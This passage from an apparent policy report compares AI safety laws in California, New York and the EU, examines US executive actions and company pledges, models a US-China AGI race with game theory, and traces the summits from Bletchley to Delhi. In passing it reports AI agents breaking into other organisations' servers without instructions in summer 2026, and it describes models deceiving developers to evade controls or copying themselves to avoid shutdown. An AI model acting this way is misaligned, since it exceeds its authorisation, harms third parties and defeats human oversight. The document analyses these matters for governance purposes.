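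Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report on a new model when they release it and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn about it.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after she signed it that December. The amended law drops the ban, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and follows California's definitions closely. New York requires faster incident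 reports than California does, and it is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk". It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market because of their reach, or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely as other businesses build on the model. Because this definition would be hard to apply to each new model, legislators added a presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

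| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add other models |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
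| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest Californian fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The largest European fine would be $600 million, or 3%. The European Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn from the market. Neither American law lets a regulator stop a release because the model is too dangerous.

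All three laws use computing power as a stand-in for danger because a developer can measure it during training, before anyone knows what the model can do. The measure is crude because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to legislators.

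The EU law is also the clearest example of an official acknowledgement becoming a duty. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and human intent reappears in the preamble to the act, which negotiators agreed on politically five weeks after the summit. The preamble isn't binding by itself, but it guided the experts who wrote the EU's 2025 code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies signing the code must assess. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the act. The EU had been working on the law since 2021 and would have passed one without Bletchley, so the summit's contribution was probably to the list of dangers.

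### Enforcement so far

California's law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a stranger's servers and hurt nobody might therefore not be reportable, although several models did something similar in the summer of 2026. The task force's demand that companies report rogue behaviour covers far more incidents, but courts cannot enforce it.

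SB 53 also lets the state punish a company for breaking its own framework. But the company writes that framework, so it can include ambiguous wording and rely on it later. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were not required in that case.

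After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, private plaintiffs brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Because only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, they sued under California's computer fraud law. Duball reports that they cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If a court accepts this, SB 53 could affect liability well beyond its own modest fines. The Los Angeles Times reported that on 16 November California also sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. A judgment is probably a long way off.

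The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's account of the Commission's earlier inquiries. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers do not cover the stage when the summer's break-ins happened.

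New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the British government has not yet delivered the AI bill it promised. There is therefore much less evidence about how statutes work than about pledges. For example, nobody can yet score 16 companies on two years of compliance with SB 53.

### What a president can do without a new law

Executive powers are faster to use than legislation. Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to make developers report on their largest training runs. Because this requirement did not need approval from Congress, Trump could also cancel it without Congress.

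In early June 2026 Trump signed an order that Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials discussed the finished framework with the leading companies at the White House in August but did not publish it, which annoyed smaller developers. The capability level at which a model qualifies for testing is classified, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026). A small developer may therefore not know whether the government would expect access to its next model.

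The administration had already shown that it could restrict AI models without the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. These controls can affect an AI company's whole business because it serves customers around the world over the internet. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

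Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. No American law requires a company to get a licence, meaning permission in advance, to release an AI model. But a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market for 19 days has a strong reason to offer its own for testing and wait for an answer. The September request that companies keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished with them also makes more sense if those agencies expect to go first.

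The label describes the effect on companies better than the procedure. Someone who applies for a licence to sell a medicine can read the criteria, receives a decision with reasons and can appeal. An AI company receives a request and faces a classified threshold, knowing what happened to Anthropic. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether officials are keeping dangerous models off the market, favouring some companies over others, or delaying everyone.

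The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its leading models without the president having recognised an extreme risk, and three months later, at the UN, Trump called the risks a hoax. But no statute or published policy sets out when the government will force a withdrawal again, so nobody can count on it to do so when a model threatens to escape human control.

### The case for promises

Voluntary commitments are faster than legislation. The companies made their first pledges within two months of the *Statement on AI Risk* and signed the accord about two months after the first summer incidents came to light. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine a developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years later, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

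Pledges are also flexible. Companies can try different methods before anyone knows which ones work, and Wang and colleagues note that pledges can apply across countries with very different legal systems. A Chinese company and an American one could both sign in Seoul, though neither would accept the other's regulator. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the September accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation.

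But the flexibility has mostly benefited the companies. Wang and colleagues found the lowest scores on commitments where compliance costs money or invites scrutiny, such as securing weights and rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Every company scored the point for describing what its models can do, which also helps market them. A developer that delays a release to fix a problem may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Commitments can't prevent this, but a law can make both wait.

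Supporters also expect promises to make later laws easier to introduce. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien asked whether the White House pledges would be a building block for regulation or a blocker. There is now evidence for both. Biden's executive order built on the pledges, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became a legal requirement in California 16 months later. By then the largest developers already had such frameworks, so legislators did not have to invent a new requirement, and the companies could hardly call it impossible to meet. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly listed the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a national system.

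Company promises have so far taken the place of a federal AI law. Trump opposes new AI legislation, and on the day companies signed the accord, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Congress has a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the signing that the legislative ideas in an earlier House report were obsolete and that consensus was elusive. A legislator who wants to delay a law can now point out that the companies have already agreed to audits.

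The accord's signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Congress could follow California's method and require each company to carry out the four layers it has already promised, with a fine for any company that fails to do so or misleads its auditor. Congress would also need to specify what the auditor must examine and who sees the results. A company that intends to keep its word would lose little from such a law and would no longer have to compete with companies that don't intend to keep theirs.

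## From shared acknowledgement to agreement between states

A national law can stop one company from profiting from another's caution, but only within that nation's borders. The United States and China have no common legislature, so each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Both accepted at Bletchley in 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both have kept building more powerful systems since. Their leaders may not believe what their diplomats signed, but even two governments that fully believed it could still race, because each might think that letting the other win would be even worse.

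### A race that fear doesn't slow

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a stark version of this problem, in which two states compete to be the first to launch AGI. Launching costs a state I. With probability π, the system does what its makers intend and is worth V to the state that launched it. Tan assumes that the other state then gets almost nothing, because the winner dominates it militarily and economically. If the system does not work as intended, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D. Safety research raises π, but with diminishing returns. If one year of research brought π to 50%, a second would bring it to 75% and a third to 87.5%.

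A state that launches first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. A state that waits while its rival launches can expect −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both expressions, so it cancels out, and launching first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ π. That condition doesn't include D, so a state would launch just as readily whether a failure would kill a thousand people or everyone. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

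A state that asked whether the launch was worthwhile in itself would need a much bigger prize, greater than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π. Suppose that a launch costs 1 and is 80% likely to be safe, and that a catastrophe would do 50 units of damage to each state. The state would need a prize above 13.75 to expect a gain, but it would launch for anything above 1.25 to avoid coming second. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a state in it launches while expecting a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the top of the region would rise to 126.25. A planner who cared about both states would count the damage to both, and with the original numbers would launch only for a prize above 26.25.

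Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can usually expect peace to continue, so the more terrible a nuclear war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain. In the AGI race he describes, refraining doesn't protect a state, because its rival launches anyway.

Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. If a state thinks its own launch would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose the state in the example above puts its own chance of a safe launch at 80% and its rival's at 78%. That two-point difference is enough to make it launch however small the prize, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the smaller the difference needs to be. Tan finds this reasoning among company heads as well. Amodei, for example, has argued that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to influence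 the industry's safety standards.

These results assume that somebody always launches. Tan describes a race already under way, in which neither state can count on the other to stop. He reports that three researchers at RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, let the two states decide beforehand whether to race. They found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. Fear of a catastrophe therefore matters a great deal while both states can still hold back, but it hardly matters once each is sure that the other won't.

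As evidence for his model, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of disaster. But leaders who did not believe the researchers would have done the same. Trump was still calling the risks a hoax in September 2026, so his policy is weak evidence of how a frightened president would behave.

### What a change of belief can do

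A small game with invented numbers helps show the difference between the two models. The leaders of two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one state races, it gets 10 and the other gets −8. If both hold back, each gets 0, and if both race, each gets 1 on average. A catastrophe replaces these payoffs with −50 for each state.

At first both leaders believe that a catastrophe is 10% likely if one state races and 15% likely if both do. If the rival holds back, racing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, compared with 0 for holding back. If the rival races, racing has an expected value of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 50 = −6.65, compared with 0.9 × (−8) − 0.1 × 50 = −12.2 for holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, each leader does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −6.65, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held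 back.

Suppose warnings then convince both leaders that the risks are twice as high, 20% with one racer and 30% with two.

| Believed risk with one racer / two | This state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | Holds back | 0 | −12.2 |
| 10% / 15% | Races | 4 | −6.65 |
| 20% / 30% | Holds back | 0 | −16.4 |
| 20% / 30% | Races | −2 | −14.3 |

Racing alone now scores −2, compared with 0 if both sides hold back, so a leader who expects the rival to hold back should do the same. But a leader who expects the rival to race should still race, because racing then scores −14.3 and holding back scores −16.4. Recognition of the danger has made restraint possible but still risky. Wrongly trusting the rival loses 2.1 and wrongly distrusting it loses 2, so holding back makes sense only if the rival is at least 51% likely to do the same.

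Both leaders have to believe the higher figures. If one still thinks the risks are 10% and 15%, that leader will race whatever the other does, and the other will do better by racing too. Persuading only Washington or only Beijing therefore does not change the outcome of this game. If the risks kept rising in the same proportion, past about 26% for one racer and 39% for two, each state would do best to hold back regardless of what its rival did, and no agreement would be necessary.

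Between those extremes, each state needs a way to verify that the other is keeping its word. Suppose inspectors catch nine cheats out of ten, early enough for the honest state to join the race on equal terms. A leader then needs to be only about 10% sure that the rival will keep its word, instead of 51%. Inspections could help even at the lower risks, where a state that cheats gains 4 if nobody notices but ends up with −6.65 if the rival finds out and starts racing too. Cheating is no longer worthwhile there once the chance of detection exceeds about 38%. In practice, though, leaders who thought the danger was small would have little reason to accept inspections.

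### When a warning raises the prize

Recognising that AI could overpower humanity can also speed up a race, because it implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. In the riskier version of the game, the leader will race again if the value it places on winning alone rises from 10 to more than 12.5. A fairly small rise in that value can therefore cancel the effect of doubling the risk.

Something like this happened in Washington before most politicians had heard of existential risk from AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites the historian Chris Miller, who attributes the restrictions to the National Security Council's conclusion that such chips would drive progress in AI. Officials came to believe in AI's power and tried to keep it from a rival.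 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described a similar fear, that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage.

As securitisation theory suggests, a warning about a rival's AI gives a state a reason to speed up its own development. A warning that nobody yet knows how to control such a system gives it a reason to slow down, because a state can't use a weapon it can't control. Politicians often give both warnings in the same speech, and their listeners can choose the one that suits them.

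People also commonly oppose domestic safety rules for fear of losing the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the more important someone thinks AI will be, the more it matters to them that the free world gets it first. But he argues that safety measures have too small an effect on the race to matter, and that the effect may not even be negative. That is a good answer to people who oppose testing or incident reports because of China, but it doesn't address an agreement to stop training the most powerful models, under which a country would lose its lead if the other side cheated.

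### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A week before the Washington meeting, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country saw the other as the problem.

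Xi opened the Washington summit by calling for AI to remain "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

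An incident channel could prevent a disaster if one government mistook an AI agent's actions for an attack by the other. Suppose an agent belonging to a Chinese company breaks into an American electricity network without instructions, much as American agents broke into other organisations that summer. Officials in Washington might blame the Chinese state. Chinese officials could call to explain what had happened and help them shut the agent down. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Officials in Washington would also need some reason to believe the explanation.

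The channel does nothing to slow the race, and within a day Trump made clear that he did not want to slow it. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Asked about cooperating with China, he replied, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September, hours before he signed the accord with American AI companies, he said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he thought doing so would make it harder for those companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals.

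Trump's reasoning makes sense for a leader in the lower-risk game, who believes in the prize but not the danger. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition. Trump also treated cooperation as sharing technology, but a country can agree to limits, or warn a rival about an escaped model, without handing over the model's weights.

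### Shenzhen, November 2026

Eight weeks later Trump sounded more willing, although his government was intensifying its technological competition with China. On 16 November, the day *Qiushi* published its essay on AI and human survival, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

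On 19 November, before he met Xi, Trump told an audience of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. According to the Chinese embassy, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. In a Fox News interview that day, Trump said both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) collected these accounts and noted that the Chinese account sets out no specific new rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the two men discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what it meant. Trump announced "joint guardrails" after this meeting.

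The only guardrail anyone has described concerns weapons. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain because Bessent, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Using a drone to select and kill one soldier would fall under the first phrase but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

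Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi seem to have extended that principle to other weapons, which would be useful progress. But the principle addresses only one way of losing control. A model could also copy itself out of a company's data centre without any military decision, and nothing that either government has published about Shenzhen covers how companies train or test such models.

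Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. States can limit one use of a technology while competing over everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. But a government that considers its lead the best defence will see any limit that reduces the lead as a threat. Limits on what the most powerful models can do matter most for loss of control, and they are also the most likely to reduce that lead.

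### The United Nations

Other governments have tried to bring the two powers into talks that everyone can join. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts and summarise the evidence each year, without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other organisations, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

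The panel could still help convince both leaders that the danger is real, which the game shows is necessary. When Anthropic's researchers said that AI might destroy humanity, Beijing took it as American fearmongering. A Chinese official can more easily accept the same finding from a panel with members from many countries, and so can an American official who distrusts Chinese scientists. But a body that represents scientific opinion worldwide will probably reach cautious conclusions, and its yearly summary will go out of date as quickly as the International AI Safety Report.

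The dialogue has a harder task because hardly any participants come to it thinking about extreme risks, as the searches of its written submissions showed. The UN Security Council heard the warning more directly on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed its members. Amodei told them that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", KSL reported. The council can adopt binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

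In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, that no international institution had yet made substantial progress on AI. They think that the UN lacks the speed, the technical skill and the power to override states on technology. The American government would resist if the UN tried to do so. In September 2025 Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

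### The call for red lines

Some advocates want states to begin with a short list of prohibitions, because they think rivals might agree on what nobody should do with AI even if they can't agree on how to use it. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie's think tank CeSIA helped organise. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce it. The organisers' suggestions included bans on giving AI command of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

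A good red line makes clear to everyone in advance what counts as a breach, which the phrase "catastrophic harm" in the Bletchley Declaration does not. It also requires a state to give up very little. A government that does not intend to let AI launch its missiles loses nothing by promising not to, provided its enemies promise the same.

The hardest red lines to agree on are those that would require governments or companies to give something up. China's government uses mass surveillance and is unlikely to renounce it because of a petition. AI companies in both countries want systems that improve themselves, so a ban on self-improvement would stop work they consider central. Each line also needs a precise test. An agent that starts a second copy of itself to finish a task faster has reproduced, in a sense, but software does this routinely. Negotiators would have to distinguish that from a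 model copying itself to avoid being shut down.

With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories asked for. The Norwegian and Finnish initiative on international control of AI has attracted mostly smaller powers that don't build frontier models. Burnham's "Manchester Compact" is a goal for 2027. The closest thing to a red line between the two leading powers is the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions, which has no published text and no known means of enforcement.

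### Checking on a rival

Some promises about AI are much easier to verify than others. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and as much electricity as a town, and satellites and power records can reveal a site of that size. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers from the outside. Tan lists three further methods: devices in the chips that record how much computing they do, independent audits of developers' safety work, and a requirement that developers show that people can interpret how their models reach decisions.

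Each method requires a state to show a rival something valuable. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. They see no reason for the United States to accept international limits on its companies when it can regulate them at home. Monitoring that counts chips and computing, without exposing the weights, would be easier to accept. But inspectors would have to keep lowering the amount of computing they look for, a problem they would share with the laws that use computing thresholds.

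The American chip controls show why such knowledge is needed and why it is hard to collect against a rival's will. The new limits on rented computing power can work only if someone knows who is renting which chips. An agreement on training would need similar information about both countries. But the controls encourage China to make its own chips, which Americans will find harder to count. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own.

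According to Tan, reliable monitoring would help most while both states were far from AGI. If the leading state could see that its rival needed years to catch up, it would no longer have to launch early out of fear and could spend the time on safety. This reverses Trump's argument, because if the United States leads "by a lot", as he says, it can be more cautious than a country level with its rival. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, although a lag in chips does not guarantee an equal lag in models.

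The same monitoring could become dangerous near the end of a race. A state that learned its rival was months from AGI might release its own unfinished system in desperation. Tan calls this "breakout" instability and proposes to reduce it by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the earlier numerical example, where a launch is 80% likely to be safe and a catastrophe means a loss of 50, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the leader to wait as long as a planner who cared about both states.

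A treaty obliging the winner to share the prize would probably be hard to enforce. Tan's race is desperate because he assumes that the winner can dominate the loser completely, and a country with that much power could ignore the treaty. Prize-sharing is more plausible if AI brings great wealth without total dominance, but then the race is less desperate to begin with. His other remedy is also hard to enforce between states. He would make whoever launches first deposit a large sum and forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate. A government could impose this on a company, but no authority can collect such a deposit from the United States or China.

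### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that foresight will break the deadlock, because the two leading powers put national advantage first, countries such as Britain want investment, and governments still disagree about basic facts. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, most likely because AI has already caused a crisis. For example, markets might freeze after a chain of AI failures, autonomous weapons might start a deadly exchange, or a developer might lose control of a model. In a crisis, politicians have to decide quickly, and opponents find it harder to block cooperation.

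The case rests on past crises. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, states agreed on international safety norms. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they set up the Financial Stability Board and adopted the Basel III rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led governments to strengthen their cyber security agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis can also fail to bring countries together. They think the best responses drew on institutions, experts and monitoring systems that existed before the crisis.

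They therefore want governments to prepare for the aftermath now. Diplomats should draft treaties, including red lines, in separable parts so that states can adopt them quickly. AI safety institutes should have formal authority in a crisis, the money to use it, and triggers agreed beforehand. Developers need ways to shut down models and distribute fixes, and governments need direct lines to each other and to the companies.

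A crisis could change both leaders' beliefs at once. An accident that killed thousands of people in several countries would be harder to dismiss as a hoax or fearmongering than any scientist's letter. In the game, it could move both leaders' estimates of the risk from the lower values to the higher ones, and each leader would know that the other had seen the accident too.

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about such "warning shots". In his model, a disaster raises the estimate of D, but this doesn't affect the decision to launch. If each state blames the disaster on the other's carelessness, the saviour premium grows and both speed up. He allows one exception, a shock severe enough to make governments impose liability or share the prize. Who is right depends on whether the two states could still stop together when the crisis came. Wilkinson and colleagues would probably be right if the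 states had a draft treaty and working inspections, but Tan's bleaker answer seems more likely if they had neither.

Within about two months of the break-ins of summer 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, one of the preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. Neither country accepted a limit on its models, and Trump explicitly refused to slow down. This response fits Tan's prediction, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do after a real catastrophe, because nobody died in the break-ins.

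Relying on a crisis is dangerous in any case, because it may come too late. Governments survived Chernobyl and the financial crash and could learn from them, but they might not survive a model escaping all human control. If control were lost gradually, there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. States may also draw the wrong lesson from the first crisis. If AI trading systems brought down the banks, states would probably agree on rules for AI in banking without regulating the training of frontier models.

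Panic is another danger. Frightened ministers could order shutdowns that cut off hospitals, or blame a foreign government for what a runaway AI agent had done. Wilkinson and colleagues expect misinformation and false blame, and want officials to plan how they would explain a crisis to the public. The United States and China could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident for their new channel, so that officials don't have to argue during a crisis about whether a call is allowed.

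## How acknowledgement fades or stalls

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm from AI and promised to meet again, which they did three times. AI became far more capable over the next 27 months, but in February 2026 most of these governments endorsed a declaration in Delhi that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

People who doubt the value of official statements think that recognition without a plan changes little. Scholars of politics and organisations have suggested several reasons for this. A statement may satisfy the people who wanted action, or officials may carry on as before. Attention may fade when costs appear. The problem may not belong to any department, or a new government may reverse course. Each reason calls for a different remedy, so it matters which ones apply.

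### Three summits after Bletchley

At first, governments described the danger much more clearly than they had in Bletchley's phrase about alignment. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ministers also planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never before agreed to develop shared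 thresholds. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Trust, safety and security together made up one of its five themes. The summit's leader, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described how the organisers put discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room, while other participants hurriedly booked hotels to present work on security threats. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

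In the final Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds they had meant to propose. The only danger they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". Britain refused to sign, partly because the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The United States also refused, reportedly because it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

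Both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later. The day before it was published, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories came closest to extreme risk when they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Endorsing the text committed countries to so little that more kept joining. There were 86 on the day of publication, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), and 89 a few days later in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The official list now has 90.

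| Summit | Signatories | Extreme risk in the final text | Next step on that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm, intended or not | Study it and meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades oversight | Propose thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None |
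| Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | None |

A change in who attended explains part of this. Britain limited Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. A country with no AI developers of its own may reasonably care more about getting access to the technology than about whether it escapes control.

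But the G7 also changed its tone, even though its membership stayed the same. In 2023 its members produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and self-replicating models. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that their 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". The longer guest list therefore does not fully explain why governments moved away from the subject.

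### When the costs appear

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public concern about a problem rises and falls. For years, experts worry about a problem that hardly anyone else notices. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who also come to believe that the government can solve the problem quickly. Interest declines once people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Eventually another issue draws their attention. Downs thought this cycle most likely when the problem doesn't hurt most people from day to day and its causes benefit a powerful group, and extreme AI risk fits both conditions.

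France is a good test because its position changed under the same president. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. In June 2023 Mistral, a new French developer of such models, raised €105 million. Late that year, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for those models and asking for self-regulation instead, around the time all three countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus notes that all this happened well before Trump returned to office, so his influence cannot explain it.

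This supports Downs's point about costs. There is less support for his claim that the public gets bored, because there is no sign that French voters had ever been excited about extreme AI risk. It was a government and a company that weighed the costs. They may also have been thinking less about the cost of safety than about the money to be made from AI, which looked much larger by 2025 than it had in 2022. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

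Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats a report in The Times that the US government had told the Paris organisers not to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. But the final statement mentions the UN several times and has a passage on energy and the environment. If the US made that demand, France ignored most of it, and probably left out existential risk for its own reasons.

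### A pledge that belonged to nobody

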